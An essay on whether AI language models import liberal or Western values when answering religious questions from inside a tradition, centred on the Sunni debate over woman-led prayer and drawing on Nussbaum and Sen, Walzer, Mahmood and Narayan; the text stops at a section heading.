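# Do AI systems import liberal or Western values when they voice reform from inside a tradition?

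## Internal criticism and how a language model comes to voice it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to answer questions in prose. People ask these models religious and moral questions, and often want an answer from inside a particular tradition, such as the one a Catholic, a Theravada Buddhist or a Sunni jurist would give. Sometimes the answer contains an interpretation that would change what most of the tradition's authorities teach, and the model presents it as the tradition's own. Some critics suspect that such interpretations come from the companies that build the models, or from training text written mostly by Western writers. Others worry more that a model that cautiously repeats the majority view may help make that view permanent.

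### One question, three answers

Suppose a user tells a model to speak for Sunni law and asks whether a woman may lead men and women together in prayer. Jurists of the four Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) hold that she may not, at least in the obligatory prayers. *I am one of the People* (Elewa and Silvers, 2010), a survey of the legal arguments, notes that the law, strictly speaking, invalidates the prayer of a man who follows her but does not forbid her to lead. Nearly everyone now argues in terms of permission and prohibition, however.

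A few early jurists disagreed. *On a Muslim woman leading the congregational prayer*, published by the network Women Living Under Muslim Laws (WLUML), names al-Muzani, Abu Thawr and al-Tabari, who worked in the ninth and early tenth centuries. They relied on a hadith (a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did) in which he tells Umm Waraqa, a woman who knew the Qur'an, to lead the people of her *dar* in prayer. The scope of the report depends on what *dar* means. If it means household, the report covers a woman praying with her family. WLUML takes it to mean locality, partly because the Prophet also appointed a man to call the people there to prayer. The American imam Zaid Shakir took the opposing position in New Islamic Directions' *Female Prayer Leadership (Revisited)*, a reply to the scholar Nevin Reda. Shakir treats the Umm Waraqa report as the only substantive evidence in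 Reda's case. In his view, the rest might affect how jurists implement a ruling but cannot establish one.

On 18 March 2005 Amina Wadud, a professor of Islamic studies at Virginia Commonwealth University, led about a hundred men and women in Friday prayer in New York. Time reported the organisers' claim that no woman had done this in public since Islam's earliest days, though Elewa and Silvers place the first known communities with regular woman-led Friday prayers in Johannesburg. Wadud argued from the Qur'an and the Prophet's practice, according to The Pluralism Project's *Amina Wadud (2005)*. Most of the clerics who responded opposed the event. An institute of Islamic jurisprudence in Jeddah said the worshippers' prayers were void and told them to repent and pray again. The Sheikh of al-Azhar in Cairo, Muhammad Sayyed Tantawi, said that a woman may lead only other women. Both reactions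 appear in a digest by MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media.

Ali Gomaa, the Mufti of Egypt, said in a television interview just before the event that the people concerned may decide where scholars have disagreed. A community that accepts a woman as leader may therefore have one, he said, though Egypt would not. After the outcry, he issued a fatwa (a legal opinion) against the practice. Elewa and Silvers argue that the fatwa may be consistent with the interview, because if the test is acceptance by the community, nearly worldwide rejection settles the question for now.

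The model could tell the user only about the prohibition. The user would hear the same in nearly any mosque, but that answer leaves out a disagreement that even defenders of the rule acknowledge. Hamza Yusuf, an influential American scholar whose 2007 article restated the case for the prohibition, said publicly six years after the New York prayer that views within Islam had always varied, as the Muslim Institute recounts.

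The model can instead recommend the permission and accurately cite Abu Thawr and al-Tabari. A traditional scholar will still want to know why, out of more than a thousand years of jurists, the model picked the few whose opinion would be popular at a modern university.

The model can also report both opinions with their standing, one as the rule of all four schools and the other as an old dissent with few followers. This may be the best solution, but both sides can object to it. A traditionalist can object that printing an abandoned opinion beside the rule of four schools gives it a weight that jurists withheld, and that a believer who wanted a ruling has received an academic discussion instead. A reformer can object to the label "minority view" because each use of it repeats the majority's verdict. Gomaa's two answers also suggest that people may disagree about what standing each opinion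 has.

### Tradition, criticism and reform

A *tradition* is a community's continuing argument about how to live, conducted with its own texts, authorities and ways of settling disputes. If a tradition were a fixed list of doctrines, a model could only report it correctly or incorrectly. Sunni law fits the definition well. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, describes disagreement among jurists (*ikhtilaf*), within limits, as an expected and often productive result of principled interpretation.

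*Internal criticism*, which philosophers also call immanent criticism, is criticism of a tradition's beliefs or practices that draws on the tradition's own texts, principles or methods. The legal scholar Mohammad Fadel gave an example in correspondence that Elewa and Silvers cite. Islamic law has a category of "beautiful innovation", a new practice that is nonetheless good. Fadel suggested that woman-led prayer could belong in it, because respect for women will not take hold in the community until men in authority pray behind them. The category is Islamic, but people could dispute whether the premise about respect is equally so. A reading counts as an *import* when it was chosen or justified on the basis of values from outside the tradition but the speaker presents it as the tradition's own.

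The *mainstream reading* of a text or rule is the one that most adherents or the recognised authorities hold. Adherents and authorities can disagree, as they do over contraception in the Catholic Church. A *minority reading* has a documented place in the tradition, but most adherents or authorities reject it. A *reformist reading* would change current mainstream teaching.

Internal criticism, as defined above, need not call for change in a liberal direction. In the early thirteenth century, Francis of Assisi and his followers took the Gospel's instructions to the apostles as a rule of life and renounced property, both individually and as an order. The stricter Franciscans later used this ideal to criticize the Church's wealth, and in 1323 Pope John XXII declared it heretical to insist that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing. In eighteenth-century central Arabia, Muhammad ibn Abd al-Wahhab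 argued from the Qur'an and hadith that asking saints for help at their tombs, a custom many scholars of the day defended, amounted to worshipping someone other than God. The movement named after him levelled tombs. Both the Franciscans and ibn Abd al-Wahhab criticized their traditions from within, and both asked believers to be stricter. A model that gave only liberal reformist readings would leave out a large part of the history of religious reform.

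### Liberal, Western, secular, and what the developer wants

Complaints about models tend to treat four ideas as one. *Liberal* values emphasize individual choice and equal rights. *Western* values are more common in, or come historically from, western Europe and its English-speaking offshoots. *Secular* reasoning leaves out God and revelation. The *developer's values* are those the company meant its model to express.

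A view can be liberal, Western or secular without being all three. Abu Thawr's permission points in a liberal direction, though he gave it in ninth-century Baghdad, and the Vatican is a thoroughly Western institution that reserves the priesthood for men. Wadud's case for equality is liberal but rests on revelation, while the Soviet state was secular and illiberal. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *It may be neither higher nor intelligence* (2024) worried that English-language text would tilt AI towards values that look "very Judeo-Christian", which would be a Western lean but not a secular one.

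The developer's values need not match any of the other three. According to Ahmad, Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN Chat runs on a model trained on Arabic and Islamic texts and is supposed to reflect Islamic values, so its developer is aiming for something neither Western nor secular. The evidence on American developers is mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that religious and ethics leaders helped Anthropic with the "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should behave. But in *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, an Economist article reposted by Douglas Jacoby, a Mr Kadous complains that secular humanism has influenced AI laboratories' thinking far more than religious ideas have. A developer with liberal views may also tell its model to stay out of doctrinal disputes, in which case the model will probably give only the schools' rule on prayer.

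The distinctions affect how one would correct a lean (a systematic tendency of a model's answers towards some populations' values). Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) covered work by researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, who tested 27 models on 150 questions about topics such as grief, marriage and addiction, and asked 1,125 American adults when they expected religion to come up in an answer. They found that models tend to leave religion out. They favour calibration, meaning that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. This might correct a secular lean, but it would not help with a model that cites scripture freely and always chooses the reading a liberal American would prefer.

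### How an answer gets its content

A model learns about Sunni law mostly in *pretraining*, when it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing and adjusts its internal numbers to predict better. What it can say about Abu Thawr therefore depends on what people wrote, in which languages and how often. In *post-training*, developers train the model further, commonly on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, to shape how it behaves and what it declines to say. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* points to this stage, with its guardrails and corrective tuning, as where developers build in values. *Steering* means instructing or training a model to answer from the standpoint of a given group or tradition. A user who types "speak for Sunni law" is steering, and so is a company that builds a religious product on another company's model.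 Ahmad's table of Islamic chatbots includes QuranGPT, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and MyQuran.online, also built on an OpenAI model. Such products presumably inherit the underlying model's habits.

A recommendation of woman-led prayer could enter at any of these points. The model may have been trained on a lot of sympathetic English commentary on Wadud, raters may have rewarded answers that treat the sexes alike, or someone may have instructed it to give inclusive interpretations. The bare prohibition could arise in just as many ways, since training text can also include fatwa websites. A reader usually cannot tell from the wording of a single answer where it came from.

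### The two worries

ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion each week, according to an OpenAI analysis of the year to September 2026 that The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reviewed. Islam accounts for 45% of them, or more than 30 million a week, and Christianity for 34%, followed by Hinduism at 4%, Judaism at 2% and Buddhism at 1%. Some 22 million of the weekly requests concern the study of religious texts, 16 million concern practices and holidays, and a similar number concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. These figures do not measure how many users ask about contested rulings or belong to the faith they ask about. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* notes that some may be learning about other people's religions, and Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion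 Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how the company recognises and counts requests about minority faiths. OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". Both camps can fairly ask whether a company can avoid that role merely by disclaiming it when its product answers so many religious questions.

People worried about imported values long before chatbots. In 1960s Iran, the writer Jalal Al-e Ahmad popularized a term of the philosopher Ahmad Fardid's that English speakers translate as "westoxification". Elewa and Silvers find the same fear in some of the angrier replies to Wadud, that reformers will combine the worst of the West with marginal rulings from the Islamic past. Applied to language models, the argument is that a tradition with a thousand years of recorded opinion contains precedents for a great many conclusions, so an accurate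 citation proves little and the choice of precedent matters more. If a company in California, or the balance of English text on the internet, determines that choice, then believers are hearing outsiders' preferences in their own scholars' voices. They cannot see this happen or argue back, and the model, unlike a jurist, is not accountable to any community for its rulings. Muslims, Catholics and Hindus would all receive the same few preferences in their own terms, until their traditions differed in vocabulary but agreed on everything a liberal cares about. Reformers inside the tradition would suffer too, because their opponents already call them agents of the West and could use a machine that mass-produces their conclusions as their best evidence.

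The opposite worry concerns *deference*, the policy of giving the mainstream reading as the tradition's answer. Critics of deference point out that somebody still has to decide whose mainstream counts, and that the choice is likely to favour governments and the well-funded institutions that publish the most. Ahmad warns that systems built to produce one fluent answer turn legitimate disagreement among jurists into an apparent consensus, and that other authoritative positions may become invisible. Millions of believers who ask such a system about prayer come away thinking the question is settled. Among them are students who might have become dissenting scholars, and what they write and teach becomes material for later models. The result could be *freezing*, in which the tradition permanently loses its minority readings or its ability to revise the mainstream one. On this view, leaving a tradition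 unable to criticise itself is as serious an outside interference as giving it foreign values. Human jurists, by contrast, preserved arguments they disagreed with. The schools of Abu Thawr and al-Tabari died out centuries ago, but the fullest surviving statement of Abu Thawr's argument that Elewa and Silvers cite comes from al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century jurist of the Shafi'i school, which rejects it.

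## When a reading counts as imported from outside

People who accuse a reformer, or a chatbot, of smuggling in foreign values usually make several complaints at once, and a speaker can be guilty of one while innocent of the rest. The charge breaks down into four claims:

- *Origin*: the idea arose outside the tradition.
- *Warrant*: the argument for the idea depends on a premise that the tradition does not supply.
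- *Selection*: the tradition contains several readings, and an outside preference decided which one the speaker gave.
- *Disclosure*: the speaker hid where the reading, or the preference for it, came from.

An imported reading fails the test of selection or warrant, and usually the test of disclosure too. It may still pass the test of origin, and the case of woman-led prayer shows why origin is a poor test.

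### Origin

TROID, a Salafi organisation in Toronto, made the origin claim plainly in a published reply to Nevin Reda's defence of the New York prayer. It argued that what was not part of the religion in the Prophet's time can never become part of it, and that anyone who brings in foreign ideas therefore implies that God's revelation was insufficient or that the Prophet failed to convey it.

The claim that woman-led prayer is imported is only partly right as history. Abu Thawr and other early dissenters allowed it, and their opinion is roughly as old as the schools that reject it. But *Contextualizing Arguments about Female Ritual Leadership (Women Imāms) in Classical Islamic Sources* (2011) argues that scholars used the story of Umm Waraqa as a legal "case", so their discussions reveal their theory but little about what congregations did. The ruling is old, but there is probably no early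 Islamic precedent for a mixed Friday congregation like the one Wadud led in Manhattan. According to IslamQA, Wadud saw the event as continuing a spiritual struggle to realise Islam's liberation of all people, which had grown out of the African-American struggle for equality. To call that a foreign source, a critic would have to treat the experience of African-American Muslims as foreign to Islam, which is odd given that Islam is a universal religion.

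Even if an idea did come from outside a tradition, that hardly sets it apart, because much else in the tradition did too. The philosopher Yolande Jansen, in *Postsecularism, piety and fanaticism* (2011), points out that divine sovereignty (*hakimiyya*), a central idea of the Egyptian Islamist Sayyid Qutb, is not a traditional Islamic notion. Qutb took it from the South Asian writer Abul A'la Mawdudi, and Islamists adopted it in competition with the modern state, which had claimed sovereignty first. The idea that people become virtuous by practising virtue, which conservative Muslim women in Cairo live by today, reached Islamic thought partly from Aristotle. The term "immanent criticism" comes from German philosophy, but *Immanent critique and Islam* (2011), by the anthropologist Irfan Ahmad, outlines the practice within Islamic traditions.

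The West has borrowed from other traditions too. In *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions* (1987), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen cite the historian Alexander Murray on how medieval Europe adopted Indian decimal numerals. Murray attributed the timing to Europeans' own aspirations and pressures, not to a bombardment by foreign technology. People today don't generally regard double-entry bookkeeping in Florence as an Indian imposition.

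If someone proved that a model's favorable treatment of woman-led prayer came from American newspapers, a Muslim would still not know whether to accept the practice. The proof would only be a reason to look harder at how the model chooses among readings.

### Warrant

To check warrant, one writes out the argument and asks which premises the tradition accepts. The argument from Umm Waraqa needs a hadith, a judgement that the hadith is sound, and a meaning for the word *dar*, but no premise about equality. Zaid Shakir thinks the argument fails, but that wouldn't mean it was imported from outside the tradition.

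Mohammad Fadel's argument from "beautiful innovation" is less clear-cut, because it relies on a claim about how men learn to respect women. But Islamic law lets jurists reason from social consequences. Elewa and Silvers recall in *I am one of the People* that the caliph Umar forbade Muslim men to marry Christian and Jewish women, though the Qur'an permits it, because he feared that Muslim women would be left without husbands. Later scholars turned such decisions into a recognised method. A premise about how people behave is therefore not foreign to the tradition just because it does not appear in scripture.

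The value behind the premise is more contentious. Most of the scholars in Elewa and Silvers's survey accept women's religious authority in terms of equity, under which the sexes receive what is due to them in roles that may differ. They do not accept equality in the sense of the same roles. An argument that starts from equality therefore starts from something its opponents deny is Islamic. Reformers can answer that Ibn al-Arabi, the great Andalusian Sufi of the thirteenth century, allowed women to lead mixed congregations without restriction, and that he had not been reading American feminists. At this point the two sides are disagreeing about what the tradition's premises are, and that is itself a disagreement inside the tradition. (John Henry Newman and Alasdair MacIntyre built whole theories of how to tell genuine development from corruption.)

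Warrant is the easiest of the four claims to test on a model, since the premises are on the screen. It is also the easiest for a model to pass, because a fluent model can draw on many hadiths and legal maxims to argue from internal premises for a great many conclusions. If the argument holds up, the reading is defensible from inside the tradition, but the reader still doesn't know why the model gave that reading rather than another.

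### Selection

A legal tradition might have five documented positions on each of a hundred questions. A speaker who always reports the position closest to a liberal American's views could cite a real jurist with a real argument from scripture every time. None of the answers would contain a mistake, but the speaker's way of choosing them is flawed because the tradition's reasons have no influence on it. If al-Tabari had forbidden woman-led prayer and a lesser jurist had allowed it on poor grounds, this speaker would have cited the lesser jurist.

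That counterfactual seems the best way to state the selection claim, and it explains why the claim is so hard to answer. Defending the reading doesn't help, because the claim is about why the speaker chose it. The speaker has to show that a stronger argument on the other side would have changed the choice. Wadud can at least point to years of published work on the Qur'an in which readers can follow her reasoning and see where it met resistance. A model asked why it preferred Abu Thawr will also produce a reason, but that reason is more generated text and may have little to do with what produced the preference.

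Muslim jurists call a version of this problem *tatabbu' al-rukhas*, the practice of searching the schools of law for the most lenient ruling on each point. Many of them condemned it even when each ruling was valid on its own. So a traditionalist who objects to a model's selections is criticizing its method by the tradition's own standards.

One reply is that everyone selects, and the Usuli Institute's *On Banning Women's Voices While Living in the Modern World* (2023) makes this point about strict readings. People at large Islamic conventions now commonly invite a woman to open proceedings by reciting the Qur'an, yet the same people insist that a woman may not give the call to prayer. When asked to explain the difference, they tend to say that Muslims follow commands in matters of worship and do not use logic. The Institute thinks the example shows how much cultural and historical baggage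 people project onto the text. If so, preferences from outside the texts have shaped prohibitions as well as permissions, and a model cannot avoid importing such preferences by always giving the stricter answer.

The outside preference does not have to be liberal, either. Nussbaum and Sen describe how Western scholars of India looked for contrasts with Europe and so emphasised mysticism. Modern Indian scholarship, which they consider heavily derivative of Western work, largely adopted this picture. A standard sourcebook by Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan and Charles Moore describes departures from the spiritual outlook, such as the materialist and atheist Carvaka school, as "relatively minor". Yet Madhava Acarya's fourteenth-century survey of the Indian philosophies devoted its whole first chapter to a sympathetic account of that school. Nussbaum and Sen accept that Indian thought contains plenty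 of mysticism, but object that the usual image leaves out everything else. A chatbot that answers every question about Hinduism in a mystical tone might seem respectful to a Western user, but it would be repeating a selection made by Western scholars.

### Disclosure

The disclosure claim does not fit the New York prayer well. An essay on Living Islam, a website that collected replies to the event, identifies the sponsor as the Progressive Muslim Union of North America and calls its approach to Islam "highly influenced by secular Western liberalism". This objection concerns warrant and selection rather than disclosure, since the sponsor was not hidden and Wadud's own commitments were in print.

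A model answers much of the complaint if it states each opinion's standing within the tradition. It could also disclose an operator's instruction to favour inclusive interpretations, if it had one. But it cannot report a preference that neither it nor its developer has noticed, and such a preference can affect which opinions it selects. Labelling is therefore worthwhile, but a sincere and fully labelled answer can still import outside values.

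### What Nussbaum and Sen ask of a critic

If selection is the serious problem, one would like to know what a legitimate chooser looks like. Nussbaum and Sen came to the question from economics. They wrote their paper for a United Nations University institute whose project asked what imported technology does to traditional values. Some of those changes seem to benefit the people who undergo them, but to say which ones, an economist has to evaluate the tradition, and people inside it may resent the evaluation as an imposition. (Simply protecting whatever most people value struck the two authors as mindless.) They wanted a method that allows criticism and also answers the resentment, and they set three conditions for it:

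1. It must be *internal*, using resources from within the culture to criticise parts of the culture.
2. It must be *immersed*, meaning that the critic judges from experience of the way of life, including its emotions, and does not aim at detachment.
3. It must be *genuinely critical*, so that traditional beliefs and practices really do face examination.

Nussbaum and Sen take their model for this from Aristotle, whom they contrast with Plato. Plato's philosopher sets human opinion aside and finds out what is good by looking at truth itself, much as a mathematician settles a conjecture without asking what answer anyone would like. Nussbaum and Sen reply with a story in which a doctor comes down from heaven and tells some old women in crippling pain that their condition is what health really is. The doctor is callous but, more importantly for them, cannot be right, because health does not exist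 apart from the creatures who have it. Patients do make mistakes about their health, but calling something a mistake means that attentive and representative patients who had looked properly at the alternatives would come to see it as one.

Nussbaum and Sen illustrate the method with Greek honour. Aristotle recorded that people called honour the main end of life. On examination, the same people did not prize honour won by bad deeds, or honour given for good deeds someone else had done. They valued it as the fitting sign of an excellent action. This conclusion describes what Greeks believed and also corrects what they said, using only their own judgements. According to Nussbaum and Sen, this kind of reflection shows people which of their values lie deepest, and they experience any change as a discovery about themselves.

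The two authors also allow an internal critic to learn from abroad, because what one culture knows about another is a fact about the first culture. Someone who criticises the position of women in Iran can refer to the freedom of women in other countries, and this is no more "external" than a reference to Iran's own past, provided that the challenge comes from people within the society who are responding to what they have learned. The authors even think such knowledge makes a better test of values, because a society may find it harder to justify excluding women or untouchables once it has seen other arrangements work.

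By this standard, many arguments about prayer do not count as imported. If a student in Cairo learns from a chatbot that mosques in Johannesburg hold woman-led prayers, and starts an argument at home because of it, the argument is internal, since the chatbot only supplied information and the student decided how to respond. The standard does not obviously cover a model that also tells the student, in the voice of Sunni law, what Sunnis ought to conclude.

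Nussbaum and Sen admit that their procedure has gaps. It assumes people who care about consistency and want to live together under a shared view of value, and it doesn't cover toleration, which they say would have to be added. They also concede that nobody has a clear rule for where one culture stops. A criticism that draws on one religious community's values can feel like an invasion to the community next door, even when both live in the same country. The problem is acute in Sunni Islam, which includes both a progressive congregation in Toronto and a seminary in Deoband.

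### The connected critic

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, puts more weight on who the critic is. Walzer's *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1985) argues that a good critic need not stand apart from society. Walzer's *connected critic* is a member who argues with other members, appeals to principles they already hold, and earns authority, or fails to, in the course of the argument. The critic may bring home new ideas from study abroad, as long as they try to tie those ideas to the local culture. This is another reason not to judge a reading by the origin of its ideas.

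Walzer contrasts two biblical prophets. Amos berated the people of Israel for oppressing the poor while keeping the festivals, and he could do so in detail because he shared a law and a history with them. Jonah walked into Nineveh, a foreign city, and announced its destruction. He could appeal only to a minimal decency that any people might recognise, and had nothing to say about how Ninevites in particular should live. Nineveh repented, so outsiders' criticism can work, but it lacks the detail that a shared law and history allow.

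*The Company Of Critics* (2002), a reissue of Walzer's 1988 study of twentieth-century intellectuals, extends the case to modern critics. A review of it, *Connecting with Everyday Life*, compares the kind of critic Walzer rejects to a lone sheriff who rides in and out of town between gunfights. The connected critic, by contrast, does not claim to have the answer. Walzer thinks critics should do more than expose a society's false appearances. They should also express its people's own sense of how they should live and insist that other hopes are equally legitimate.

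Membership alone isn't enough, though Walzer can sound as if it were. Members can be ignorant, bribed or cruel. But a connected critic has to live with the result, and other members can answer back and hold the critic to account for being wrong. Wadud, for example, had to face other Muslims after the prayer, and still does.

### Whether a model can be immersed

By Walzer's standard, a language model is not a connected critic of any tradition, because it has no congregation. It does not pray or attend the mosque whose rules it helps to change, and it may speak as a Catholic to one user while speaking as a Theravada monk to another.

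Nussbaum and Sen are less strict, and say that an outsider can criticise a culture after learning enough about it. They recommend history and especially literature, because people describe their own culture in the stories they tell. They add that even natives may lack direct experience of the alternatives and have to learn about them in the same way. A model has processed more Islamic history, and more stories, than any human outsider could. But Nussbaum and Sen think emotions show a person what matters, so the reader must respond to the stories with feeling and imagination, and detached judgement is not enough. It is an open question whether any such response occurs in a model, and a user has no way to check. As far as anyone can tell, then, models do not meet the immersion condition, though this does not show that no model could.

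The story about the doctor suggests a partial way around the requirement that a critic be immersed in the tradition. A good doctor need not have the patient's disease, and the final test of a diagnosis is whether attentive patients accept it. Similarly, a model might not need to be immersed if immersed people examine its proposals and can reject them. The model would then be a source of suggestions to a community of critics, but this would not justify its speaking as that community's voice to a lone user.

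A defender of the model may give a simpler reply, that the critics are Abu Thawr, Wadud and Fadel, all of them Muslims, and the model only passes on their words, as a library would. On this view, the model doesn't need to be immersed in the tradition any more than a library does.

This reply works quite well for quotation and fair summary, because human critics met the condition when they wrote, and copying their arguments does not undo that. It fails when the model composes an argument of its own. A model asked for the best case for reform may join one jurist's premise to another's conclusion and add a consideration from a modern essay. Even if the parts are Islamic, the result may be an argument that no Muslim has ever made, and so it has no immersed critic as its author. The reply also fails when the model says "we", because the user then hears a member of the tradition speaking.

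Selection is a worse problem for the reply. A decent library has room for both al-Mawardi and Abu Thawr, but a two-hundred-word answer has room for only one or two opinions, and something has to pick them. An outsider can pass on the views of genuine insiders and still choose which insiders are heard, as the United States government has tried to do.

### America's search for moderate Muslims

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American policymakers took a strong interest in what Muslims believed. In 2003 RAND, an American research organisation, published the clearest statement of the selective approach, Cheryl Benard's *Civil Democratic Islam*, with funding from the Smith Richardson Foundation. Benard sorted Muslims into fundamentalists, traditionalists, modernists and secularists by their positions on "marker issues" such as polygamy, women's dress and criminal punishment. According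 to the preface, this lets readers see which part of the spectrum is "generally compatible with our values".

Benard then advised policymakers to "support the modernists first" by publishing and distributing their works at subsidised cost, getting their views into the Islamic curriculum, and bringing their judgements on religious interpretation to a mass audience. Benard also proposed supporting traditionalists against fundamentalists. Among the schools of law, Benard wanted to encourage the Hanafis, whom the glossary calls more liberal on most matters, and have them issue opinions that would weaken Wahhabi rulings. Benard also wanted to make Sufism more popular.

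The arguments here are Islamic in both origin and justification, since the modernists were Muslims with their own reasons and the Hanafi school is more than a thousand years old. Outsiders influence only the choice of whom to amplify. Benard also quotes the introduction to a study of Islam and pluralism by the scholar Abdulaziz Sachedina, which a Washington think tank had funded. According to the introduction, Sachedina knew he could "highlight" the parts of the Qur'an that stress individual dignity and freedom of conscience. Benard drily remarks that other authors were having equal success in finding quite different values in the same book.

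The government's own programme went further in one respect. *Hearts, Minds, and Dollars* (Kaplan 2005), an investigation for U.S. News, reported that President Bush had approved a classified strategy called Muslim World Outreach, which stated for the first time that the United States had a national security interest in what happens within Islam itself. Because officials thought America was "radioactive" among Muslims, they worked through friendly Muslim states, foundations and reform groups. Kaplan found that American money had funded Islamic radio and television, school coursework, think tanks or mosque restoration in at least 24 countries. In Indonesia it supported more than 30 Muslim organisations, and one talk show on Islam and tolerance was sent to stations in 40 cities. The grants were not strictly secret, but an official described them as "done in a subtle manner". The disclosure claim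 applies here as well, since aid workers said that in Pakistan a rumour of American funding was enough to make parents take their children out of a school.

The programme's cost is unclear. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood, its best-known academic critic, puts the funding at $1.3 billion. Kaplan reports nearly that sum for all American spending on public diplomacy, so the outreach programme's share would be smaller.

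RAND's report drew objections from several sides. *Blaming Islam*, from the American Muslim research institute ISPU, complained that the report urged support for one group and opposition to another while ignoring how the groups were connected to each other and to ordinary Muslims. Benard had warned that American backing might endanger or discredit the people it was meant to help. The report also came up in the argument about women and prayer. Elewa and Silvers cite it in their notes on the reactions to Wadud, beside an article entitled "Assessing the Gender Insurgency of Professor Amina Wadud". Nothing in Kaplan's investigation connects American money to the New York prayer, but people who know that a government has been sponsoring moderates may suspect any moderate of being sponsored.

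The precedent is strong evidence that a speaker can import outside values even while relaying only authentic insiders. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular model does so. RAND had a stated political aim, a list of preferred groups and a budget it could recommend how to spend. A model might lean the same way without anyone intending it, or might not lean at all. Indonesian scholars who took an American grant to write about Islam and democracy may still have reached the right conclusions.

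### Mahmood and the assumptions reformers share with Washington

In a 2006 article, "Secularism, Hermeneutics, and Empire", Mahmood examined the RAND report and the outreach programme together with the writings of liberal Muslim reformers, chiefly the Egyptian scholar Nasr Hamid Abu Zayd and the Iranian philosopher Abdolkarim Soroush. Readers took the article to be calling the reformers American stooges. Mahmood replied in The Immanent Frame's *Secular imperatives?* that the article did not analyse the reformers' motives, and that they oppose American geopolitical interests in the region and do not see themselves as serving them. Mahmood was analysing the assumptions "about knowledge, history, language" that their programmes of reform nonetheless share with the State Department's idea of enlightened religion.

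Abu Zayd held that people can know the Qur'an only through human language, which gets its meaning from a time and place, so interpretation should be historical and scientific. American policymakers also thought Muslims needed a historical approach to scripture, and they associated traditional devotion with backwardness. In Mahmood's view, this form of secularism reshapes religion by encouraging believers to treat scripture and ritual as symbols to interpret flexibly, in line with liberal government. It leaves out believers such as the women she studied in Cairo's mosque movement, who understood the veil as a duty and wore it as part of becoming modest, rather than to symbolise modesty or announce an identity.

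Mahmood is describing the background ideas that determine which premises seem reasonable, before any question of warrant arises. None of the four claims quite captures this. It gives a reason to examine even answers that recommend no reform. A model that says the headscarf "symbolises" modesty has already adopted one side's account of what the headscarf is, even if it then sets out the case for and against it fairly. Likewise, the even-handed answer about prayer, which dates and attributes each opinion, may reflect the outlook of a historian of religion more than that of a believer who wants to know what God requires. But medieval jurists also catalogued dissent by name, so this way of answering is not unique to historians.

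The literary theorist Stathis Gourgouris called Mahmood's argument "anti-secular" and said it reduced the reformers to an echo of an enemy think tank. Jansen, who accepts much of the critique of secularism, thinks Mahmood misreads Abu Zayd. Abu Zayd placed reform in a long Islamic line of thought that engaged with Europe but hardly copied it, and he later described the Qur'an as a living discourse without giving up the historical method. In Jansen's view, Mahmood dismantled the opposition between secular and religious but replaced it with one between secular and pious, which wrongly puts believers like Abu Zayd on the secular side.

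Jansen also wants the politics of the case restored to the discussion. Hirschkind's *Heresy or Hermeneutics*, an account of the case that Mahmood drew on, describes how Cairo University refused Abu Zayd tenure after an unfavourable committee report, and how an Islamist lawyer then sued to divorce him from his wife on the ground that his writings proved him an apostate. Jansen adds that only one of the three professors on the committee had judged Abu Zayd unqualified. That professor, Abd al-Sabur Shahin, was also an Islamist preacher and a partner in an Islamic banking venture that Abu Zayd had criticised after a financial scandal. The court declared the marriage void, and the couple stayed in the Netherlands. These events make it difficult to treat the dispute as a contest between two theories of interpretation.

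Feminists also worried that Mahmood's sympathy for pious women left out women who want to be free of traditional practices. *The radical intellectual legacy of Saba Mahmood*, a friend's tribute, answers that Mahmood never meant to demolish equality or freedom, only to make their advocates less certain that everyone else should want them in the same form.

Jansen seems to have the stronger argument about Abu Zayd. Even so, a sincere and politically independent reformer may hold assumptions that come from outside the tradition. But sharing an assumption with outsiders does not show that the reformer borrowed it, let alone that it is wrong. Two parties may agree because one influenced the other, because they faced the same modern problems, or because the assumption is true. Evidence that a model talks about scripture the way Abu Zayd and the State Department do would not show which of these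 explanations is right.

### Narayan on the charge of Westernization

Critics told the philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, that feminism was a Western import and that an Indian feminist had therefore sided with the West. In her essay "Contesting Cultures", which Oberlin College's *Issues of Multicultural and Global Feminism* summarises, Narayan replies that her feminism began at home. As a child she watched her mother's unhappiness in a household that offered her mother little justice, and she could see that something was wrong without reading any foreign book. Her family also gave her contradictory instructions, telling her to get an education and be capable but also to be subservient to men. A daughter who takes the first instruction seriously will sooner or later question the second.

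Narayan then notes that people apply the word "Westernization" to feminism but seldom to television sets. Many of the customs that nationalists defend as ancient and national belonged to a small part of the population, and some were fairly recent. People therefore make the accusation against changes they dislike, whether or not those changes are foreign, and it lets them dismiss a critic without answering the criticism. Herr (2014), in *Reclaiming Third World Feminism*, describes male nationalists who used a charge of "inauthenticity" to keep feminists out of national politics. She quotes Narayan's insistence that the feminists' views are as rooted in experience of their cultures as those of the compatriots who accuse them.

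This is a strong argument against dismissing a reading because it sounds Western, and it applies with some force to model auditors. An auditor who, in the name of cultural respect, marks every egalitarian answer about Islam as a sign of Western bias is telling Muslim women who hold those views that they do not really belong to their own tradition.

But Narayan's defence depends on her having grown up in that house, which makes the criticism hers, and Indian. A model did not grow up there, so her childhood can't explain why it produces the same sentences. The defence can still cover the model's user. A woman who has spent years praying behind a partition, and who asks a model whether any jurist ever thought otherwise, already has a complaint of her own. An answer about Abu Thawr doesn't give her that complaint, but what the model includes and omits may determine which arguments she takes back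 to the mosque.

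## The values models express, by default and when told to speak for a group

If something other than a tradition's own arguments determines which readings a model gives, the same influence should also appear when the model answers questions unrelated to any tradition. Researchers look for it by giving models opinion surveys that social scientists have used for decades in dozens of countries. The surveys ask about God, divorce, obedience and government, and researchers compare the model's answers with those of people in each country.

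### From a questionnaire to a number

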